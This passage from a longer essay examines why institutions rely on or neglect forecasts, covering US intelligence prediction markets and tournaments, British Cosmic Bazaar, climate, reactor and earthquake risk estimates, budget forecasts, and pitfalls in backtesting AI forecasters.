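A ministry could run all these tests and build up an excellent record without anyone using the forecasts. Between 2010 and 2020, US intelligence agencies paid for two large forecasting projects. The human forecasters did well when researchers scored them, but analysts hardly ever mentioned their forecasts in finished reports. Premise 1 of the argument makes a track record necessary for reliance, but in this case a good record was not sufficient.

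### A market on the classified network

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 on the American intelligence agencies' classified network. Employees and contractors with top-secret clearance traded shares in future events, such as a North Korean nuclear test. They played for points because real money might have created conflicts of interest. The Pentagon's research agency had set up a market in 2003 but quickly shut it down after a controversy about betting on national security, according to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022).

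*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the classified market. To compare the market with ordinary intelligence work, researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports and posted matching questions on it. The reports used words instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts wrote down the probabilities the reports seemed to imply. Those probabilities missed the outcome (0 or 100%) by an average of 42 percentage points, compared with 30 for the market.

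This is weaker evidence for the market than it looks. At least two readers gave probabilities for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of these their readings of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points, much as Kent's colleagues had differed over "a serious possibility". The readers had also written down their own forecasts before opening each report, and a later reanalysis found no significant difference in accuracy between those forecasts and the market's. So the market was more accurate than the probabilities readers inferred from the reports, but it may not have been more accurate than a good analyst who wrote down a number. The market was also not well calibrated, since only four of 15 events with a market probability of around 70% happened.

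The market's larger problem was that no agency wanted to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running an everyday service was outside their research mission, and the money ran out in 2020. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that analysts had cited the market in 10 to 20 finished reports in total, or about one report for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts.

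### The tournament

IARPA's other project, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), was the tournament in which the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters. It ran from 2010 to 2015, with five teams that IARPA chose from universities and industry, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. Horowitz writes in *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3* that there were about 100 to 150 questions a year. The organisers averaged each team's Brier scores over every day that a question was open, so a team scored better if it moved towards the right answer early.

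The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won by a wide margin every year. Its forecasters could state a probability instead of having to trade. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* attributes the project's success to finding talented people, training them in probabilistic reasoning, having them work in teams, putting the best in elite teams, and using new algorithms to combine their forecasts.

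The algorithms gave more weight to forecasters with better records, then pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. In an example from Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, an average of 80% became 95% and an average of 30% became 15%. The forecast is pushed outward because each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Someone with both pieces should multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%, but the two forecasts still average 80%. Squaring the odds corrects this. It also turns 30% into about 16%, so both adjustments in the example are close to what squaring gives.

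Ciocca and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project was 25 to 30% more accurate than the classified market, where intelligence analysts with access to secrets traded. The project's winning forecasts combined those of thousands of ordinary volunteers and several dozen superforecasters, though people often describe the result as superforecasters beating analysts. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has corrected that description and admits that imprecise wording on its own website added to the confusion. It has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. The two groups also forecast in different ways, since the analysts traded on a market while the volunteers answered a poll, and algorithms combined their answers. The project also ran its own market, which was only slightly more accurate than the analysts'. Much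 of the gap may therefore come from the way the forecasts were combined.

Even so, the agencies had paid for a method that seemed better than what they had, and they could have used it with their own staff. They circulated the project's training course to analysts, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include forecasts from such polls in finished reports.

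### Twenty-five interviews

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence to find out why governments have made little use of forecasts shown to be accurate. The interviews took place between June 2021 and May 2022, and the interviewees included regional analysts, military planners, ambassadors and a National Security Advisor. Half had worked in government for 12 years or more. The researchers had drawn five possible explanations from earlier scholarship, and they recorded every explanation that each person's answers supported.

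| Explanation | People (of 25) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 | 60% |
| Lack of interest in probabilities | 14 | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 12 | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 2 | 8% |
| Opacity of the method | 2 | 8% |

Bureaucratic politics limited the use of forecasts mainly because analysts had nothing to gain from them and no office was responsible for promoting them. "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible," one interviewee said. Another thought that agencies only do what the law requires. Congress passed such a law for the Hurricane Center, requiring it to report its errors against a target.

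Some interviewees thought analysts might also see the forecasts as a threat. The market weighted junior and senior analysts' opinions equally, and a scored record would show who had been wrong. Tetlock made a similar point about prominent experts at a conference in June 2026 (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He said that if they give numbers, "the best they can do is tie", and that they will more often lose status.

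People who mentioned lack of interest usually meant that senior officials had no use for probabilities. One said that few important decisions depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Some decisions would be the same at either probability. Suppose moving embassy staff out before a possible coup would cost £2 million, and a coup would cause losses equivalent to £20 million if they were still there. The ministry should move them if the chance of a coup is above 10% (£2 million divided by £20 million), so both forecasts lead to the same decision. If the move cost £6 million, the threshold would be 30% and the two forecasts would lead to opposite decisions. An official who ignored probabilities would not notice when the difference mattered.

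Ciocca and colleagues found that most officials would rather read a percentage than a phrase such as "likely", which American intelligence standards let analysts use for anything from 55 to 80%. Their report also draws on 25 interviews and shares an author with the other study. The two studies' findings are compatible, because someone can prefer "70%" to "likely" without needing either.

The interviews have clear limits. Samotin and colleagues found most of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or academic contacts, so these people probably liked forecasting more than their colleagues did. They gave opinions about causes, and could all be wrong. The main question was how new forecasting projects could get past the research stage and become permanent, so someone who suggested publicising the results would count as blaming ignorance, even if they thought the old projects had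 failed for another reason. And with 25 people, the order of the top three explanations could easily be due to chance.

The low figure for opacity is the easiest to misread because, as Samotin and colleagues acknowledge, few officials had used the forecasts enough to be bothered by not understanding them. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd's forecast in a report, most people wanted to know how the method worked, and several wanted to know who had taken part. The researchers mention only one person who asked for the track record.

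### What more outcomes would change

If these interviewees are right, a longer track record would reduce only one of the three main obstacles, doubt about accuracy, and perhaps not by much. The market and the tournament had already produced hundreds of outcomes, but often people had never heard of the results. One former analyst didn't know the market was valuable and thought it was a pastime for "people who were bored". Another interviewee thought the agencies had tried too early, before Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* made the research well known in 2015.

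More outcomes could even strengthen the other two obstacles. A longer record shows more clearly which analysts forecast less accurately than the crowd, and gives those analysts more reason to keep it out of their reports.

The need for quick, clear outcomes can also make forecasts less interesting to officials. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo written by forecasting advocates for the American administration that took office in 2025, says that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of relevance to policy. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues complained that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". For example, a minister who wants to know whether NATO will weaken might get a probability that 20 members will reach a spending target. Her advisers can score that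 forecast and add it to their record, but she may stop reading it.

Most of the people who blamed lack of interest thought that one powerful supporter could overcome it. If a senior official asked to see the crowd's forecast every morning, analysts would have a reason to provide it. One interviewee thought that a few stories of accurate forecasts changing an important decision would do more than any rigorous study of accuracy. He may be right about what persuades people, but judging forecasters by such stories rewards whoever predicted the last disaster. An AI company with a poor system could tell such a story after one lucky forecast.

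The history of other projects also suggests that having an owner who will use the forecasts matters more than accuracy. Ciocca and colleagues list thirteen American forecasting programmes that began between 1994 and 2018. By 2022 only the oldest, the CIA's Political Instability Task Force, was still running. It builds statistical models to predict which countries are likely to become unstable. Several of the others were research projects that were always meant to end, so their closure isn't a failure in itself. But the researchers didn't hand them over to anyone who would keep using the results, a gap between research and everyday use that officials call "the valley of death".

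### When people see a machine make mistakes

A long record also contains many errors, and in earlier experiments on algorithm aversion, people forgave an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine experiments with 4,820 participants, in which people were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. This reluctance would be an especially bad problem for strategic advice.

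One explanation is that people care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, but little about the difference between a bad miss and a slightly worse one. They therefore prefer whichever method they think is most likely to be almost exactly right. In an unpredictable subject, the best algorithm is seldom that accurate, so they would rather take a chance on human judgment, even if it is worse on average.

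Suppose a minister faces ten crises, each with a 70% chance of ending peacefully, and seven of them do. A machine that forecasts a 70% chance of peace each time gets a Brier score of 0.21, the best anyone could expect, but it is never exactly right. An adviser who confidently predicts peace every time is exactly right seven times and completely wrong three times, for a worse score of 0.30. If the minister cares most about how often her advisers are exactly right, she will prefer the confident one, and a longer record will not change her mind.

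However, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Professionals who made forecasts regularly, including people working in American national security, relied on the algorithm's advice less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Supply-chain planners can already do this by overriding their software.

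These experiments lasted minutes or hours, with little at stake and nobody's career involved. Hurricane forecasters, by contrast, see their AI models fail every season and keep using them. Dislike of a machine's mistakes probably makes officials slower to adopt AI forecasters, but an organisation can get used to such mistakes if someone makes dealing with them part of the job.

### Cosmic Bazaar

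Britain has had more success in getting officials to take part. In April 2020 its government launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament where civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies estimate the probability of events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by a certain date, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Within about a year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. Ciocca and colleagues report 19,000 by November 2021.

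A former British intelligence officer describes the forecasting programme in Arc Digital. About 200 people forecast regularly, and 30 to 40 questions are open at a time. The forecasters are anonymous and use only public information. They can comment on each other's reasoning, attend seminars on the subjects of the questions, and see a ranking by accuracy. One aim was to make time for longer-range questions, which officials tend to neglect while dealing with the current crisis.

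This design deals with some of the American obstacles. Anonymity protects senior officials who forecast badly, and public information makes it easy to include other departments and allies. Ciocca and colleagues present the tournament as a possible model for the United States.

But a large number of forecasters is not evidence that any minister or department relied on the forecasts. The results of Cosmic Bazaar are not public, so people outside the government can't tell whether the forecasts are accurate or whether anybody uses them. The former officer thought it was probably too early to judge Cosmic Bazaar's effect.

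The American agencies tried again in February 2022, when the National Intelligence Council's new project, INFER, opened a public forecasting site and planned two more for government staff. On average, the officials whom Ciocca and colleagues interviewed saw a 74% chance that the government would adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years. Three years later, the Federation of American Scientists was still asking the Director of National Intelligence, in a memo, to resume work on the idea.

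### Do officials have a point?

Officials' reluctance is partly reasonable. A prediction market price of 50% might mean that traders have excellent evidence on both sides, or that they have none. If they have none, a minister might do well to wait and gather more, but if the evidence is already excellent, there may be nothing more to learn. The Lowy Institute points out that American analysts have to state how much confidence they have in their evidence as well as how likely an event is. Nobody can state that confidence for a market, because nobody knows why each trader is buying or selling.

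The comparison between the classified market and the 41 reports offers weak evidence that a report's reasons are useful even when its forecasts are poor. After reading a report, the five analysts revised their own forecasts. In 37 cases they moved in the opposite direction to the one the report implied, and in 32 of those the change made their forecast more accurate. They had apparently learned enough from the report's account of the situation to see that its conclusion was wrong. The researchers picked out this small group of cases afterwards, but someone who had received only the report's forecast could not have made the same correction.

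Harford thinks a forecast is often valuable because of the work that goes into it. A good planning exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to think through several possible futures in an orderly way. If they ask a machine for the number, they miss that thinking, just as someone who has a language model write an essay misses the thinking that goes into the drafts. He cites Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. A cabinet that has debated the chance of a war and settled on 40% may also be better prepared if it comes than one that read the figure in a briefing.

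AI forecasters can partly address this objection because they can give reasons for every forecast. Unlike with a prediction market, an official can ask an AI system what evidence it used, what would change its forecast and what the best opposing argument is. She can also ask it her own question without waiting for a tournament to include that question. Ezra Karger, who leads ForecastBench, said at the same conference as Tetlock that researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about.

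Fluent reasons are a poor guide to a forecast's accuracy. Harford remarks that language models and experts are both good at sounding plausible, which is why he values testable forecasts. An official can still use a system's reasons to look for something she has overlooked, and she can check the facts behind them.

A cabinet that relies on a machine's forecast also loses the benefit of thinking the question through itself. A ministry could keep that benefit by having officials write down their own forecasts and reasons before they see the machine's, then discuss the largest differences. This would take an afternoon instead of a few seconds, so busy officials might skip it.

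### AI forecasters in government

Apart from weather services, there is little public evidence that governments relied on AI forecasters in 2025 or 2026. Intelligence agencies could be using them in secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that they aren't. The public discussion is mostly about what officials should do. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the June 2026 conference that she wanted predictive tools to take her "up to the point of decision". After that, she wanted human judgment and a person who was responsible.

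An AI forecaster would avoid some of the difficulties the prediction market had. It doesn't need thousands of officials to trade, and a single analyst can consult it without waiting for the agencies to agree on a shared platform. That may lead analysts to use it without keeping a record. An analyst might ask a chatbot for a probability, change a sentence in a report and never mention it. The institution would then be relying on a forecaster without having decided to, and it wouldn't have the forecasts it needed to score later.

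An office would still have to pay for the system, store its forecasts and compare them with what happened. Analysts would also have to accept a record that might show the machine doing better than they do. The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes that agencies review how forecasts influence decisions. A ministry could do this with an experiment on routine matters, such as travel warnings. Officials would write down what they intended to do, then see the AI's forecast alone in a randomly chosen half of the cases and the forecast with its reasons in the other half. The ministry would compare how often they changed their plans in each half to learn whether the reasons made them rely on the forecasts more. It could later score the forecasts to find out whether that reliance was justified.

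## Why are some forecasts trusted before they can be checked?

American intelligence agencies had forecasts with a good record but hardly used them. Other institutions act on forecasts that nobody can check yet. English planners consider the sea level forecast for 2125 before allowing new houses near the coast. Nuclear regulators weigh the risk of accidents that have never happened, and engineers design buildings for earthquakes that come once in thousands of years. All of these cases seem to contradict Premise 1 of the argument, that institutions wait for a track record.

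### Climate projections

Developers in England should assume that a new home will last at least 100 years, according to the Environment Agency's *Flood risk assessments*. For a coastal site in the south-east, they have to consider sea-level rises between 2000 and 2125 of 1.2 metres, which 30% of the projections exceed, and 1.6 metres, which 5% exceed. The agency also has to decide the future of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from tidal floods. Its *Taking an adaptive approach* sets deadlines of 2040 for choosing an option and 2070 for having it in place. The deadline for choosing used to be 2050, but that left too little time for planning and approval, according to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The agency checks the estuary every five years and revises its plan every ten, so it can still correct some mistakes before 2070.

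Governments began to act on climate projections long before anyone could check them. More than 150 countries signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, only four years after the NASA scientist James Hansen presented his best-known projections to the US Senate. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* that climate scientists may wait decades for a trend to stand out from natural variation, so they have relied more than weather forecasters on understanding and testing the physical processes. Physicists had measured in the laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that more of it would warm the planet.

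Scientists also check whether their models reproduce the climate of past decades. This is weaker evidence than the tests of DeepMind's cyclone model on storms from years it had not trained on, because climate modellers may have adjusted their models to fit the same decades. A better test is whether the theory predicts something that other explanations would not. If greenhouse gases cause the warming, the lower atmosphere should warm while the stratosphere above it cools, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Early satellite and balloon measurements showed the lower atmosphere warming less than the models predicted. Better data now show the expected pattern, though the air above the tropics has still warmed less than in most models.

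Some old climate projections can now be checked. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with the warming that followed, and ten were consistent with it. But projected warming depends on how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people emit, which a physicist cannot be expected to foresee. They therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of extra heating from human activity. By that measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, for example, had 54% too much warming, but its heating also rose 27% faster than the real heating. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the margin of error.

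These 17 projections provide much less evidence than 17 independent outcomes would, because they were all tested against the same global warming. That one outcome is still strong evidence, since the rival forecasts were far apart. In the early 1970s scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so anyone who extended that trend would have wrongly predicted more cooling.

Some of the models were right partly by luck. Several from the 1970s ignored the time oceans take to warm up, which made them too sensitive, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Errors also partly cancelled in a sea-level projection from 1996. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the actual rise was 9, according to Tulane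 University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the panel had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated something else by about one. The ice-sheet error is a concern for planners who need to know the sea level in 2125, because the ice sheets could contribute far more by then.

Half a century of observations has also not shown which climate models are best. Hausfather's update in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* shows that the newest generation of models has, on average, warmed about 25% faster than the real world since 1970. The IPCC therefore gave less weight to the hottest ones. Over the last 15 to 20 years, however, the real world has warmed faster than the older models projected.

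Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming* that natural variation held temperatures down during the period that earlier researchers used to rule out the models that predicted the most warming. They estimate that if carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, the world will have warmed by 1.9 to 2.6°C by the time it doubles, compared with the IPCC's range of 1.2 to 2.4°C. Part of their evidence comes from satellite measurements of the heat entering and leaving the Earth. Aris (2026) reports in *The world is on track to warm 25% more* that the climate scientist Drew Shindell is not yet convinced that these measurements are a good way to judge models. If Gyuleva and colleagues are right, scientists discounted some of the more accurate models because of a few unusually cool decades.

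The models are also less reliable for particular places than for the whole planet. Simpson and colleagues list the rise in global temperature among the models' successes, but most models wrongly predicted that the temperature contrast across the tropical Pacific would weaken. They also missed a strengthening of the winter winds over the North Atlantic, which affects rainfall in Europe.

### Reactor accidents

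Nuclear regulators have even fewer outcomes to work with. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to know how often a reactor will suffer core damage, meaning that its fuel overheats badly enough to threaten public health if the radioactive material escapes. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report by the commission's staff, explains how the commission estimates this frequency without waiting for accidents.

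Engineers start with something that goes wrong and draw an event tree, a diagram of what else would have to fail before the core was damaged. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes how they multiply the probabilities along each path and add the results for the paths that end in core damage. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once in 20 years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the staff restore power too late one time in ten. If at least one works, the cooling pumps still fail one time in 10,000.

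| Path to core damage | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators fail and power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.000002 |
| A generator works but the pumps fail | 0.05 × 0.9996 × 0.0001 | 0.000005 |
| Total | | 0.000007 |

Nobody can observe a rate of one accident in about 140,000 years, but engineers can start a generator hundreds of times and count the failures. The commission found that the failure rates of individual components in its risk models were generally consistent with operating experience. For whole safety systems, the estimates were reasonably close for four of the five types it examined, and there was too little data on the fifth.

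Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 is correct only if the generators fail independently. If a single cause, such as a flood, disables both on one occasion in 500, the total more than doubles, to 0.000017 a year. Each generator would still pass its tests about as often as before. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out nearly all its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

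American regulators had been acting on such estimates for decades. In 1988 the commission began to require plants to withstand a complete loss of alternating-current power for a set time, because risk studies had shown how dangerous such a loss would be. Companies that want approval for a new reactor design must include a risk assessment. The commission never decides on the estimates alone, and it often needs to know only how much a change to a plant would alter the risk. Siu and colleagues point out that this difference is less sensitive to errors in the model. For example, if engineers have overlooked an accident that is equally likely before and after a repair, their estimate of the repair's effect, which is a causal forecast, is still right.

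The early risk studies also identified dangers that most engineers had neglected. In 1975 the first full study found that small pipe breaks and human error could matter more than the large pipe break that plants were designed to survive. Four years later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, coolant escaped through a stuck valve. The operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

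Accident rates are harder to confirm. Recent estimates for American reactors average about one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years of operation. American reactors of the usual type had one such accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the estimate had been right throughout, the chance of at least one accident in that time would have been 17%, so the accident is only weak evidence against it. The American record also gives the estimate little support, because it is compatible with rates from about 1 to 80 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, according to calculations by Siu and colleagues.

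The worldwide record is less favourable. One count has six damaged reactors in 15,400 reactor-years, three of them at Fukushima. Counting Fukushima as a single event leaves four accidents. If every reactor had been as safe as the American estimates implied, the chance of four or more accidents would have been under 1%.

Siu and colleagues reply that this comparison treats all reactors as interchangeable, although designs differ and owners have made many improvements since the early accidents. This is a fair objection to applying the world average to a modern American plant, but it also makes the estimates very hard to refute, because after any accident engineers can say that the reactor was different or that they have since fixed the fault. Siu and colleagues still accept that a large gap between the estimates and the worldwide record is a reason to re-examine the models.

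For some new designs the estimate is as low as one accident in 25 million years. At that level the main risk is that the engineers have missed something. If there is a 1% chance that they overlooked a flaw that would cause an accident every 10,000 years, that possibility alone adds one accident per million years, 25 times the official figure.

### Large earthquakes

Seismologists can learn about a fault from smaller earthquakes and from other faults, though they cannot test its parts the way engineers test the parts of a generator. American building codes have long used maps of the shaking that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once in 2,475 years, though instruments have recorded earthquakes for little more than a century.

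The main link between small earthquakes and large ones is a regularity called the Gutenberg–Richter law. If N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M in a region, then

log₁₀ N = a − bM,

where a depends on how active the region is and b is usually close to 1. With b = 1, a region that has ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or more should have one a year of magnitude 6 or more, and one every ten years of magnitude 7 or more. A small error in b matters a great deal at the top of the scale. For magnitude 8, b = 0.9 implies one earthquake in about 50 years and b = 1.1 implies one in 200.

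The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project that began in 2007, tests earthquake models on future earthquakes. Researchers submit their forecasts or code in advance, and a separate testing centre scores them, so nobody can adjust a model after seeing the result. The project grew out of an experiment in California, where researchers forecast earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more from 2006 to 2010 in each of 7,682 small areas. There were 31 such earthquakes, but 16 were connected with one large earthquake just across the Mexican border, which left about 15 independent events. A model that used the locations of past small earthquakes was among the best.

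Pooling earthquake records worldwide covers more large earthquakes, about 15 a year of magnitude 7 or more, and can correct a misleading local record. Official assessments in Japan did not allow for a magnitude 9 earthquake off the north-eastern coast, where none seemed to have occurred in recent centuries. In 2008 the geophysicist Robert McCaffrey argued from the global record that nobody could rule one out on any long boundary where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. The magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011 happened on such a boundary and caused the tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, with waves more than twice as high as the plant's owners had prepared for.

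An AI adviser could pool data on conflicts in a similar way, since the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson found in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a pattern much like that of earthquakes. This pattern gives a rough base rate for very large wars. It provides weaker support for forecasts of any particular war, because small and large earthquakes break rock by the same process, whereas leaders may handle a border skirmish differently once they fear a nuclear war.

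### Forecasts for a budget

Governments rely on economic forecasts even though the outcomes arrive every few months and show that forecasters are bad at predicting recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 with actual growth. Forecasters usually sensed that a recession year would be different, but they badly underestimated the fall in output until the year was almost over. Official forecasts were no better than private ones.

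Finance ministers go on using the forecasts because they cannot draw up a budget without an estimate of national income. Suppose a minister expects national income to be £3,000 billion and taxes to take 40% of it. If income turns out 1% lower, the government will have about £12 billion less to spend. If each department used its own forecast, the spending plans would not add up, so a mediocre forecast that everyone uses is more helpful to her than a slightly better one that half the cabinet rejects.

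Trust also depends on who makes the forecast. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, found that official forecasts in 33 countries tended to be too optimistic, especially three years ahead. Chile largely avoided this by letting independent panels of experts estimate the long-run growth rate and copper price used in its budget. In 2010 Britain moved responsibility for the forecast from ministers to the Office for Budget Responsibility, which must by law assess the accuracy of its past forecasts every year. The office overestimated productivity growth for most of its existence, and in November 2025 it cut its long-run forecast to 1% a year. The government still used the office's figures. They were often wrong, but ministers had no realistic alternative that was clearly better, and their own figures would probably have been more biased.

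### Could an AI adviser offer the same grounds?

Officials can test parts of some strategic advice. Suppose an AI system advises a minister to break a blockade. It gives an 80% chance that the ships will be ready in time, a 90% chance that they will then get past the mines, and some chance that the rival will then back down. Naval exercises can check the first two figures. But if nobody can estimate the chance of the rival backing down more precisely than 10 to 60%, the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from 7 to 43%. The tests have hardly reduced the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the step they don't cover. The steps may also not be independent. One event can cause several failures, as when a flood disables two generators, and a rival can deliberately attack the weakest step.

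No accepted theory of strategy could support the adviser's forecasts the way physics supports climate models. Climate scientists who disagree about clouds still agree that energy is conserved, and they can work out what follows from that. Experts on deterrence disagree about whether troops at a border prevent an attack or provoke one. A language model is trained on both sides' arguments, but its forecast does not follow from principles that both sides accept. An AI system might one day propose a better theory, and people could then test its short-range consequences, much as scientists looked for the predicted cooling of the stratosphere. Those tests would take time and require some observed outcomes, though perhaps far fewer than it would take to establish a track record on wars.

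Professional accountability depends on being able to find out how someone reached a conclusion. Siu and colleagues count it as a strength of reactor risk models that a reviewer can trace how the inputs lead to the results and try different assumptions. Engineers who sign a careless risk assessment can lose their jobs or reputations. A language model has no career to lose, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer. Its developer could accept legal liability, but may no longer exist by the time advice about the 2040s can be checked. An AI system could, however, write out an explicit model, such as an event tree with a source for every number, which human experts could examine and take responsibility for. They could then use the AI's work without having to trust its judgment, but only for questions that such a model can represent.

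The easiest way to get an institution to rely on a forecast before it can be checked would be to require it by law. Parliament could require the defence ministry to start its planning from an AI system's estimate of the probability of war, just as it made one office responsible for the budget forecast. The ministry would then rely on the system whether or not it was accurate.

These cases show that premise 1 is false as a description of how institutions behave. They do less damage to premise 4, which holds that nothing else can give an institution good reason to believe a machine that has no record. Physical theory did give governments good reason to believe the climate projections of the early 1990s, and regulators can learn something about accidents they have not seen from tests of generators and pumps. A need for one agreed number gives a finance minister a reason to use a forecast, but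 not to believe it. So an institution's acceptance of a forecast doesn't show that the forecast is accurate, or even that the institution thinks it is.

Credit ratings show how badly trust in untested forecasts can go wrong. For decades American regulators wrote the ratings of a few private agencies into their rules, so banks and pension funds had to pay attention to them. The agencies had a long record of rating ordinary company bonds, but the complicated mortgage securities of the 2000s were new. The agencies' models underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell nationwide. According to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Investors around the world had treated the top rating as proof of safety, partly because so many other institutions did.

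## What evidence could replace missing outcomes?

Investors who trusted the top credit ratings had little to go on except the agencies' reputation. A ministry choosing an AI adviser could ask for better evidence, and researchers have proposed several kinds that don't take decades to collect. If any of them works well enough, premise 4 of the argument, that nothing can stand in for a missing track record, is false.

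### Leaks from the future

A backtest tests a forecasting method on past events, using only information from before they happened. If an AI system had no information from after 1990, a ministry could ask it for twenty-year forecasts and score them immediately. Weather services run similar tests on archived data, but a language model's training data usually includes accounts of the events it is supposed to predict.

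Testers therefore pick events from after the model's training data ends and let it search only older web pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows with many examples that knowledge of the future still gets in. Sometimes the choice of question gives away the answer. For example, someone testing a forecaster in 2025 might use a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the test includes only questions that have already resolved, the answer must be no. In one set of test questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early and needed no forecasting, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason. Questions that testers write afterwards from news reports can be worse. One was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street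 in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

Search engines also give hints about later events. A search for "jan 6" that excluded pages from 2020 onwards still returned articles about American politics, although few people linked that date with politics until a crowd stormed the Capitol in 2021. One page had the wrong date. Another, about the Electoral College, would hardly have ranked so high in 2019. In a backtest on a past war, a search that ranked an obscure border town first might give an adviser the same kind of hint. Official figures can mislead too, because organisations revise them. Enron revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the numbers that investors saw at the time.

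Even the date when a model's knowledge ends is uncertain. OpenAI gave October 2023 as that date for one version of GPT-4o, and the model answered that it had no information about any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

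Leaked knowledge doesn't always improve a forecast. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) tested a language model that read central-bank documents as part of an economic forecast. A probe showed that the model had memorized later data, but this made no measurable difference to accuracy. A ministry couldn't assume the same would be true in its own backtest.

### Models that stop at 1913

A cleaner method is to train a new model entirely on old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built one from English writing published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it books from Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions. Developers normally use examples recently written by people or other models to teach a model to answer questions. Such examples would have brought in modern ideas, so Luo and colleagues allowed only example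 answers whose words came from an old document, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

The researchers checked for leaks by measuring how probable the model rated descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It rated events after 1913 as less probable than earlier ones, whereas a modern model's ratings changed little over time. Such checks are necessary because an earlier model from another team, with a cut-off of 1930, correctly named the American president in 1936.

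A model like this could make 25-year forecasts about empires and alliances that historians could score immediately. But it isn't very capable. It correctly answered 43% of a set of easy science questions, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. On a harder set it got 28%, hardly better than guessing among four answers. If it failed to foresee the First World War, a minister would learn almost nothing from that about the AI systems of 2026.

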